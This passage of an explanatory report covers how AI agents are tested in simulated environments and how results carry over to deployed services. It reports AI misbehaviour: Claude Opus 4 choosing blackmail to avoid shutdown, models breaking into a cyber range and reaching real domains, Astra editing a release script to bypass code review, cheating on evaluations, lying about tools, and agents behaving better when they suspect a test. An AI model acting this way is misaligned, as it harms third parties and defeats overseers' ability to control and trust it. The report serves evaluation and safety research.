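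This definition can save money. Tao and colleagues give the example of a radio map, which engineers can draw in 10-metre or 10-centimetre squares. If the agent makes the same decisions with the coarser map, the finer one is a waste. Similarly, a copy built to test an invoice agent that works through an API doesn't need to reproduce the colour of the buttons, but it must return the right error when a payment exceeds the limit.

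Tao and colleagues would compare the two environments by logging states, actions and rewards while the real network runs under its usual controls. This avoids disturbing the network with experiments, but normal operation rarely includes the actions a safety evaluator worries about. A year of logs from a well-run accounts department may not contain one attempt by a clerk to approve their own invoice, so the logs can't show what the live system would do if an agent tried it, and someone has to make the attempt to find out.

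### Checking a copy against its original

The check itself is simple, if tedious:

1. Put the copy and a test account on the original into the same starting state.
2. Collect requests. Take ordinary ones from the logs, then add unusual, badly formed and forbidden ones.
3. Send each request to both systems.
4. Compare the replies, ignoring differences that should be there, such as the time of day.
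5. Compare the states afterwards. A clone can answer "payment sent" and forget to change the balance.
6. Log every mismatch, and note whether an agent could notice it or take a different path because of it.
7. Repeat the check whenever the original changes, and at regular intervals in case nobody announces a change.

The evaluator has to send a lot of requests. By the same rule that applied to tests without a failure, 300 requests with no mismatch show only that the mismatch rate is probably below 1%. An agent that makes 50 requests per task could still run into a mismatch in

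$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

of its tasks. With 3,000 clean requests, the figure falls to about 5%. Both figures assume that the agent's requests resemble the ones in the check. An agent looking for a way round a control will choose stranger ones, which is why the forbidden requests deserve more than their natural share.

Mismatches can also let an agent cheat. If it succeeds by using a fault that the builders accidentally introduced into the copy, its score doesn't show that it could succeed in the live system. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The surest way to catch cheating is to read the transcripts of successful runs.

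The evaluator may also want to know whether the agent's scores agree, since two systems can match on every single request and still differ over a long task. A website clone, for example, may lack the pop-ups, slow pages and changing stock of the live shop. The evaluator can have the agent do the same harmless tasks on both. Of 200 tasks, suppose the agent completes 20 only on the clone and 8 only on the live site. The clone's score is then six percentage points too high, and the standard error of that difference is

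$$\frac{\sqrt{20 + 8 - (20-8)^2/200}}{200} \approx 2.6\ \text{points}.$$

The difference is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The counts are invented. The 28 disagreements are more useful than the average because each one identifies something the clone gets wrong. This comparison works only for tasks that are safe to do on the live site, and the evaluator has to assume that the clone is about as accurate for dangerous tasks.

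### A twin of the skies over England

Air traffic control suits this kind of check because controllers already record nearly everything they do. In Project Bluebird, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the British air traffic service, built a digital twin of the airspace between 19,500 and 66,000 feet that the London Area Control Centre manages. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project uses the twin to train and test AI agents that direct aircraft.

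The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The records include radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, weather, and controllers' instructions, called clearances. An agent can issue 11 kinds of clearance, such as a new heading or a lower altitude. It can look up the wind forecast, as a controller would, but not the wind that actually moves the aircraft in the twin. Each aircraft has a simple simulated pilot that responds to the agent's clearances after a realistic delay, and testers can make the pilot misunderstand them.

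A tester chooses one or more sectors of airspace for the agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere repeat their recorded flights, and the twin begins to simulate each one when it comes under the agent's control. The agent therefore faces the traffic that a real controller faced that day. But recorded aircraft can't react to the agent, so if it hands over too many aircraft at once, the traffic in the neighbouring sector still follows its recorded paths. Testers can reduce this problem by putting a person in charge of that sector.

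#### How it models an aircraft

The standard model of aircraft performance, BADA, comes from the European agency Eurocontrol. It calculates a climb or descent using energy equations and the speed, thrust and drag settings for each type of aircraft. Every simulated Boeing 737-800 given the same clearance therefore descends in the same way, whereas real descents vary with the aircraft's weight, the airline's procedures and the pilots' habits.

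Pepper and colleagues replaced the fixed settings with random ones. They reduced the speed, thrust and drag curves from past flights to a few numbers each, then fitted a statistical model to how those numbers vary. To simulate a flight, the twin draws a new set of numbers, rebuilds the curves and feeds them into BADA's equations, which rule out physically impossible flights. If every simulated descent were identical, an agent could memorize them in training and then do badly with real traffic, and an evaluator testing it would never see how it handles an unusually slow descent.

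#### How closely it matches

The published checks concentrate on descending 737-800s because the 737-800 is the most common type in this airspace and descent is the hardest phase to model.

| What Pepper and colleagues compared | Twin | BADA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the bottom of the descent, over many flights | Distributions differ by 31.8 seconds on average, and by 15.8 percentage points at the widest gap | Not given |
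| Average error in airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots |
| Average error in rate of descent | 566 feet per minute | 1,009 feet per minute |
| Replay of 31 training exercises | Average error below 500 feet and 2.5 nautical miles in every exercise | Not given |

The 15.8-point gap means that, at some moment after the descents begin, the twin and reality differ by that much in the share of aircraft that have finished descending. Pepper and colleagues admit that such distances are hard to interpret, and regulators have not yet set a threshold for them.

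The errors in airspeed and descent come from one week of traffic in July 2019. For that comparison, the twin ran in a mode that predicts only the most likely path for each aircraft. It clearly beat BADA, but an error of 566 feet per minute, if it persisted for two minutes, would put the predicted altitude off by more than the usual vertical separation of 1,000 feet. Part of the error comes from variation between pilots, which no single prediction could capture and the random mode is meant to represent. The distribution of descent times is therefore more relevant to testing an agent, although it covers only one aircraft type in one phase of flight.

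The last row is a direct example of sending the same requests to a copy and its original. Trainee controllers had worked through each exercise 32 times on NATS's own simulator. The team started the twin from the same positions, issued the trainees' clearances at the same moments, and measured the distance between each aircraft and its counterpart every six seconds. College instructors suggested the limits of 500 feet and 2.5 nautical miles because they thought smaller mismatches would hardly affect conflicts between aircraft.

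All 31 exercises passed easily, but they compared the replica with another simulator, so they don't show how closely it matches real airspace. Averages can also hide brief errors. In a 30-minute exercise, a position error of 10 nautical miles lasting two minutes would add less than 0.7 miles to an aircraft's average error, even though the aircraft might have passed another one during those two minutes. The largest error near each conflict would be more useful for judging safety.

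The exercises let the team grade agents as it would grade people. In January and August 2025, assessors judged each agent on three half-hour runs, using the format of the trainees' first simulator exam. One rule-based agent went from "unsatisfactory" in all four areas to "satisfactory" in three. The assessors also looked for things that near-miss counts and fuel use would not have measured, such as whether the agent's plan made sense.

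#### Arguing that it is good enough

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, organise this evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that engineers use for safety-critical systems. The top claim is that the twin has enough accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses. Narrower claims support it, each with its evidence, assumptions and the reason for choosing that evidence. One branch runs from the whole twin to its model of aircraft paths, then to 737-800s, then to their descents, and ends at the comparison of descent times.

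They distinguish accuracy from fidelity more sharply than evaluators usually do. Accuracy measures how closely the twin's numbers match the recorded data. Fidelity also covers whether the twin includes everything relevant in enough detail and behaves plausibly. A twin could place every airliner perfectly and still lack fidelity because it leaves something out. This one mostly excludes military aircraft and simplifies the busy airspace below, where flights approach London's airports.

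Keane and colleagues do not yet say they have established the top claim. They present the argument as a map of the evidence they still have to gather, which is useful to outsiders largely because they can object to one branch without accepting or rejecting the whole twin. Evidence on live data is clearly missing. Pepper and colleagues describe a live feed with very little delay, while Keane and colleagues write that the ability to handle live data is still in development. The published figures all come from old recordings and training logs, so they do not test the live feed.

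### A simulated company that two models broke into

Anyone with the data can measure how much the airspace twin differs from the real airspace. A simulated company isn't a copy of any particular company, so its builders can only argue that it resembles real ones, and readers have to work out how each difference would change the result.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run. The range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. The builders did not plant a route in for the models to find. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without human help.

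GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11, not counting one that an unrelated fault ended early, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish an easier range, a small, weakly defended network, and AISI recorded three successes in ten attempts.

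Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence about this range. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of 12 successes would be $p^{12}$, and setting this to 5% gives a lower bound on $p$ of about 78%. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they count as only one sample of the world's companies. More runs would narrow the estimate for Zero Energy but would not reduce the uncertainty about other networks.

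The differences from a live attack don't all push in the same direction:

| Feature of the test | Likely effect, compared with an attack on a real company |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | Success looks easier than with the public product |
| Nobody was watching for the attack or responding to it | Easier |
| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start, though no login credentials | Easier |
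| Some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation | Easier |
| The network had no old, forgotten systems | Harder than at many companies |
| It had no real users, who make mistakes | Probably harder |
| The internet was off | Probably harder, since the models couldn't look things up |
| No person guided the models, and AISI could have given them better tools or a bigger budget | Harder |

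The Straits Times reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do when nothing holds them back, since the test could only have missed abilities they had. But their success rate against companies with a good security team could be lower than it was in the range.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Haigh also observes that the range may be more secure than many live networks, and Help Net Security quotes Haigh's view that it is "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. That last judgement combines evidence of the models' skill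 from the range with the NCSC's knowledge of ordinary companies' security.

The most important thing missing from the test may be the need to avoid detection. A human security team would have time to notice an attack that takes 15 hours, but an attacker trying to stay hidden might behave differently. The models had no reason to hide, because nothing in the range penalized them for setting off an alarm. In the terms of Tao and colleagues, the reward was wrong for a test of stealth. AISI could add defenders and end a run when they catch the model, which would make the test more like a real break-in.

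The setup error also shows why a check needs to include abnormal requests. The models got their extra access by disguising where their connections came from, so a check that used only undisguised traffic would probably have missed the error. AISI plans to fix the range and then test from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This will separate the difficulty of getting in from the difficulty of the steps that follow, which the present result can't do.

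### Simulated users and real people

Many agents spend most of their time talking to users, which Zero Energy did not have. Typically, the evaluator has a language model play the user and gives it a character, a goal and some facts, such as "You bought the wrong size of shoe and want to exchange it, but you've lost the receipt." The model then chats with the agent, and the test software checks whether the right exchange appears in the shop's database. Running thousands of these conversations costs little, and no customer's words leave the company.

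The weakness of using language models to play customers is that they tend to write clearly, stick to the subject and answer the question. A real person may leave out the order number, change their mind halfway or give up. The questions GPT-4o wrote to test document search had a similar fault.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people on shopping tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated how well the agent did with real people on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. These errors could offset each other in an overall average and make it look about right.

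An evaluator can check for this by giving the same tasks to volunteers, but the trial has to be large. With 100 simulated and 100 real conversations and success rates near 70%, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, too wide to detect a nine-point error reliably. Detecting one with 80% probability takes about 400 conversations of each kind. It is cheaper to use several models as customers and compare the scores. If the scores vary a lot, the simulation is unreliable. Some real conversations are necessary even if the scores hardly vary, because the models may share the same faults.

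Simulated users are better suited to testing attacks than ordinary service. A simulated malicious customer who tries 1,000 ways to get a refund doesn't have to be typical, because one success is enough to show that the agent has a weakness, provided the clone's refund system works like the real one.

### When the model recognises the test

Even an accurate replica gives a misleading result if the agent realises it is in one and behaves better than it would in the live system. Replicas can contain many clues, such as a made-up company name, a mailbox where every email is from the same week, or a suspiciously easy-to-find document that is the only one that would let the agent break the rules.

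Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, and people reached 0.92. Both did better on agent transcripts than on chats. Later models are unlikely to be worse at this.

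Agents can also look for evidence that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent learned that it was probably under test and learned details about the evaluator that the evaluator hadn't meant to reveal, and both are failures in a confidential test. If the model's owner receives the agent's transcript, it receives those details too.

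At least some models seem to behave differently when they think they are being tested. In Anthropic's experiment *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and found information it could use to blackmail the executive. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test, it chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. The runs were grouped by the model's own answers, so other differences between them might explain part of this very large gap.

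A simple calculation shows what this does to a score. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 10% of the runs that it takes for real and 1% of those that it takes for tests, and that it recognises 60% of the tests. The evaluator will measure

$$0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 1\% = 4.6\%,$$

less than half of the 10% that would occur in live use. More runs in the same replica would only make the wrong figure more precise. The evaluator could set aside the runs in which the agent mentions a test, but an agent can recognise one without mentioning it.

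A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real system for part of a test. CyberScoop reports that in July 2026, during a hacking test by the security company Irregular, a misconfiguration let OpenAI's models reach the public internet, where they broke into a real domain that they mistook for part of the test. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in an AISI test the same week, agents took unsanctioned action aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. A model that has learned to treat suspicious surroundings as a test may be more dangerous when real surroundings look odd.

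Turning off the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy, prevents that kind of harm. It also gives the agent another clue that it is in a replica, because few working computers are cut off from all networks. Evaluators can put copies of common websites inside the replica, though an agent may notice that they are out of date.

A more realistic test can elicit different behaviour. With no planted route to find in Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. These models were also more capable than their predecessors, so the range alone does not explain the difference. In tests of misconduct, greater realism should bring the agent's behaviour closer to what it would do in live use, which may well worsen its score. If rule-breaking rises after an evaluator improves a replica, that doesn't show that the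 model has changed.

To measure how realistic a replica is, the evaluator can mix its transcripts with some from the live system and ask another model to tell them apart. An AUC near 0.5, which is no better than chance, would suggest that the replica is realistic. The company may refuse to release real transcripts, but it can run the test itself and publish only the AUC. Replaying real conversations would make the replica harder to recognise but expose more private data, because the most convincing details are usually in the records the replica was meant to protect.

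## Carrying the result over to the deployed system

A good score from an enclave or a replica shows how a model performed in a test. Before a customer can rely on that score, someone has to establish that the live service runs the same model. If it does, the next question is whether the model behaves with real users as it did with the evaluator.

### Proof attached to every reply

A company can settle the question of identity by serving its customers from an enclave as well. Schnabl and colleagues designed a step for this, to follow the Prepare and Audit steps that put the model's hash and score in a public log:

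1. A new enclave downloads the log entries and includes them in its attestation, so users can see in advance which model it will accept.
2. The owner sends in the encrypted weights. The enclave hashes them and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the log.
3. The user checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt $p$. The enclave runs the model $M$ and produces a reply $x$.
4. The enclave returns the reply with a signed statement,

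$$A_{M,\,p \to x,\,R} = \big(\{H(M),\, p,\, x,\, R\},\ \mathrm{PCR},\ \sigma\big),$$

which ties this reply to these weights and to their audit result $R$. A user who gets a harmful reply can take the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something, and the company can't blame another model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use a similar record in court to show which model was driving at the time of an accident.

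The statement is weaker when the company audits a compressed model and serves the full one, which the design allows because the log links the two. The score attached to the reply then comes from testing a different set of weights. The statement also leaves out any hidden instructions and filters, unless they are part of the approved enclave software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a fuller record for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. It covers the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template, and the application before and after the software cleaned it up. A chatbot's record could cover its instructions and filters in the same way. Bicakci stresses that such a record shows what processed an input, not that the decision was good.

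Doing this for millions of users would require changes to the design as well as faster hardware. In the published design, each user session gets a fresh enclave with empty memory. At the loading speed that Asad and Grunseid measured, a 744-gigabyte model would take about three and a half minutes to load before it could respond. A large service would have to keep the weights loaded and erase each user's data between sessions, which puts more code inside the enclave for outsiders to check. Every update to that code changes the software measurement, so a company that updates weekly needs someone to review and approve a new version every week. The company would also need protection against replayed messages and a way to replace old keys, both of which Schnabl and colleagues omit from their description.

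Someone then has to check the statements. If the company's own app checks them, users still have to trust the company. But not every user needs to check. If 1% of replies came from outside the audited enclave, 300 independent spot checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the company can't tell which users are checking.

### Comparing samples of answers

Most services attach no proof, so an outsider has only the text to go on. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed collecting one pile of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the live service, and testing whether both could have come from the same source. As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe it, the method counts the positions at which two texts have the same character or token. Let $k(a,b)$ be that similarity, $x$ and $x'$ two trusted answers, and $y$ and $y'$ two live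 ones. The test statistic is

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

If the same model wrote both piles, an answer resembles those in the other pile as much as those in its own, and $D$ is zero apart from noise.

But honest services differ too. One may set a higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. Another may penalise repetition or add its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. *API-TAIL* adapted the 2024 method and a 2025 successor to tolerate all these legitimate settings. With 200 requests, neither detected a service that answered 10% of them with another model. The comparison comes from a company that adapted the rival methods itself, but it does show that tolerating legitimate settings can make a substituted model harder to detect.

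*API-TAIL* gets round the problem by scoring each answer separately. It takes the surprise $s_t$ of each token under the claimed model, subtracts the surprise $H_t$ that the model would expect on average, and divides by the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together. The method removes most of that shift by finding the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. In the trials, it raised an alarm when the count out of 200 answers exceeded a limit of five to eight, depending on the model and the type of request.

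The method is worst at catching a switch to the previous version of the same model, which may be the substitution an evaluator most wants to catch. When one deployment of Qwen3.6-27B stood in for Qwen3.8-27B on long answers, the method caught it at most 7% of the time, even when the older model wrote a quarter of the answers. The method can also raise an alarm when the weights are right. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, it flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt. But services using 4-bit weights almost always passed audits with short answers. A flag is therefore a reason to ask the provider what has changed, and a pass can't rule out an older or compressed version.

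Substitution does seem to happen, at least among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models in places where the official service is expensive or unavailable. They found 17 such services used across 187 research papers and tested three in depth, covering 24 model endpoints. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

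Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence of a substitution, not proof, and don't extend the figures to the other 14 services. The figures also don't describe what model owners do on their own platforms, but they are a good reason for an evaluator not to test through an intermediary. A pass covers only the days the test ran, since a reseller can change its supplier overnight.

All these methods need the claimed model as a reference, and only the owner has a closed model. During the enclave test, while the audited weights are loaded, the evaluator can also run a few hundred disposable prompts and keep the answers. The evaluator can then send the same prompts to the live service each month and compare its answers with the saved ones. If the owner will reload the audited weights, the evaluator can instead send live answers back into the enclave to calculate how improbable they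 are under those weights. For the models of about 30 billion weights in the *API-TAIL* trials, scoring 200 answers took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

### Why exact matching fails

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt on two systems, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum depends on where the rounding happens. So the simpler test, checking that the audited model and the live service give identical answers, fails. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 100 and 0.4 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

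A GPU adds millions of numbers in an order that can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other users' requests it is handling, and the order can change the result. In some models, other users' requests can also affect which sub-networks process a given word. Most of the differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times, produced 80 different answers even though the software always took the most likely word. Engineers can remove most of this variation on fixed hardware and software, but a big service uses several kinds of chip and changes its software often.

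*DiFR* allows for these differences by checking one token at a time. To choose a token, serving software typically takes the model's score $\ell_i$ for each candidate, adds random noise $g_i$ scaled by the temperature $T$, and picks the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The noise comes from a seed, a number that starts the random generator. A verifier with the same weights and seed can therefore reproduce the noise. The verifier feeds in the prompt and the provider's whole answer, works out which token $\hat t$ it would have chosen at each position, and measures how far the provider's token $t$ fell short:

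$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t}.$$

If the tokens match, the gap is zero. If rounding changed the choice between two closely scored tokens, the gap is small. A different model produces large gaps more often. Because the verifier always continues from the provider's own text, one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. The verifier then averages the gaps and compares the average with averages from honest machines of several types.

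In the trials, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). For one model, it was less reliable at detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, because honest runs on two kinds of GPU already differed by a similar amount. A verifier that accepts runs from more kinds of hardware as honest will therefore let more small changes pass.

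The method requires the provider to share the seed or to answer with random sampling turned off. It also requires the weights, so the verifier has to run in an enclave if the model is closed. A second version compares compressed activations and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. But activations show only that the model could have processed a text, so a provider could write any answer it liked, run it through the right model and send the matching activations.

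Checks on the output also catch faults that a hash or attestation of the weights alone would miss. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions.

### When a result should lapse

Many changes to a live service leave the weights untouched, and some of them affect behaviour more than a new version would.

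| Change | Does the hash of the weights change? | What the evaluator should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version or further training | Yes | The whole test |
| Weights stored at lower precision | Yes | A sample of prompts on both versions, compared answer by answer |
| Lower precision for the model's working memory | No | The same comparison |
| Serving software | No | An identity check on live answers, then a short version of the test |
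| System prompt | No | Every test of how the model responds to users |
| Filters | No | Tests of the whole service, but not of the bare model |
| Tools or permissions | No | Every test of what the agent does |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how quickly the system around a model can change. OpenAI published the card with the model on 3 September, and on 29 September added an appendix about dots, always-on agents that run on the same model. A refusal rate measured in a chat window is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it works unattended. According to the card, its tests of difficult requests ran without the safeguards around the model, so changing a filter would not affect those scores.

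Results can also turn out to be wrong because of ordinary mistakes. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original test. Anyone who had copied the first figures into a safety case would have needed to know about the correction. A result should therefore have a date and a version number, and the evaluator should keep a list of the people relying on it.

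Behaviour also drifts when nobody announces a change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). For a typical kind, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt and changes in what people ask may each explain part of this. Either way, a matching hash isn't enough to show that a result is still current. Under a sensible rule, a result would expire when anything in the table changes, an identity check fails, or a fixed period such as three months passes, whichever comes first. The owner should have to report the changes, because an outsider can't see most of them.

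### Replaying real conversations

A company can estimate how a new model will behave by testing it on old user conversations. OpenAI has used this method since its GPT-5 models. Its staff take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and counts cases of known kinds. After release, the staff run the same count on real traffic to check how accurate the estimate was.

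Williams and colleagues applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They made their forecasts for GPT-5.4 from conversations with GPT-5.2. The table gives rates for eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
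| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21.

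Replay predicted large changes better than another OpenAI test, which uses prompts that earlier models handled badly. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in seven. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change did about as well overall. Replay had the smaller error in 11 of all 20 categories, and in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a forecast matters most. The forecasts weren't made entirely before release, because the team improved its software afterwards, but nobody on the team had seen the outcomes when it finalized the predictions.

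To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the observed rates. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test software and the live service, not from users asking new questions. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Anyone who builds a replica can do the same check by running the current model in it first and comparing how often known behaviours occur there and in the live service.

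#### Whose conversations count

Replay uses real people's messages, and the privacy rules that protect them also limit which uses the forecast covers. OpenAI used conversations only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. A hospital's use through a business account would therefore be missing from the sample. The company publishes only totals, but it still processes the text, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote it.

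An outside evaluator normally can't see these conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, whose users agreed in 2023 and 2024 to share their chats. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data, which is surprisingly close given the age of the chats. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected to agents than in the rest, probably because WildChat contains little agentic work.

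A clean room would let an outsider grade replays of the private conversations and receive only the counts, though the outsider would still have to trust the owner to supply a fair sample.

Sampling more conversations doesn't solve the problem of rare disasters. OpenAI puts the practical limit for detecting failures at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

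#### Replay for agents

An agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model can't safely act on the live ones. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. In a June 2026 experiment, that model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. A judge comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

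OpenAI used a version of this on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, replaying the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier agents. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 runs by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be explained by chance. In one flagged run, Astra edited the release script to bypass a safeguard that allowed software releases only from reviewed code.

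The simulation looked less realistic this time, since the judge preferred it in 42.6% of comparisons, though a different model did the judging. More worryingly, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's result because several models produced the original traffic. After OpenAI excluded tasks where either model expressed suspicion of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The comparison between the two models therefore looks fairly reliable. The rate of 34 in 54,218 is a less reliable guide to Astra's behavior in live use, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

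### Correcting a score with paired runs

An evaluator with no archive of real conversations can use paired runs, like those that checked the website clone, to correct the replica's score. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 2,000 runs in a replica, or 2.0%. The evaluator draws 100 further tasks and runs each one in both settings. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Fails live | Succeeds live |
|---|---|---|
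| **Fails in the replica** | 2 | 1 |
| **Succeeds in the replica** | 5 | 92 |

The live system produced four more failures than the replica, or 4.0 percentage points. Adding this to the replica's score gives

$$2.0\% + \frac{5-1}{100} = 6.0\%.$$

The uncertainty comes partly from the 2,000 replica runs and partly from the 100 pairs. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{2{,}000} + \frac{5 + 1 - (5-1)^2/100}{100^2}} \approx \sqrt{0.0031^2 + 0.0242^2} \approx 0.024.$$

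A rough 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 10.8%. The replica alone would have given 1.4% to 2.6%, which is narrower because it leaves out the difference between the replica and the deployed system.

Nearly all the uncertainty is in the second term, so the evaluator should spend its money there. If the proportions stayed the same, the interval would change as follows:

| Replica runs | Paired tasks | 95% interval |
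|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 1.2% to 10.8% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 1.3% to 10.7% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 3.6% to 8.4% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 4.4% to 7.6% |

Eighteen thousand more replica runs barely move the interval, while 300 more pairs halve it.

With so few disagreements, even the direction of the correction is uncertain. If the two settings were equally hard, six disagreements would still split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. The evaluator can't say with confidence that the replica is too easy, but it also can't keep reporting 2.0% as the live rate.

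It should also check whether the replica makes the estimate more precise. The 100 live runs alone give a failure rate of 7%, plus or minus 5.0 points, which is hardly worse than the corrected estimate's margin of 4.8 points. The replica helps more when the two settings fail on the same tasks. If two tasks failed in both settings, one failed only live and none failed only in the replica, the margin would be about 2.0 points with the correction and 3.3 points from the live runs alone.

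The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The 100 tasks and the 2,000 are random draws from the same pool, and that pool resembles what the agent will face in use.
- The model, its instructions and its tools stay the same throughout.
- The same rules decide what counts as a failure in both settings.
- The runs don't affect one another. An agent that empties a live account on Monday changes every later test on that account.

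As with the clone, the evaluator has to assume that the replica is off by the same amount on tasks too dangerous to run live as on tasks that can be run live.

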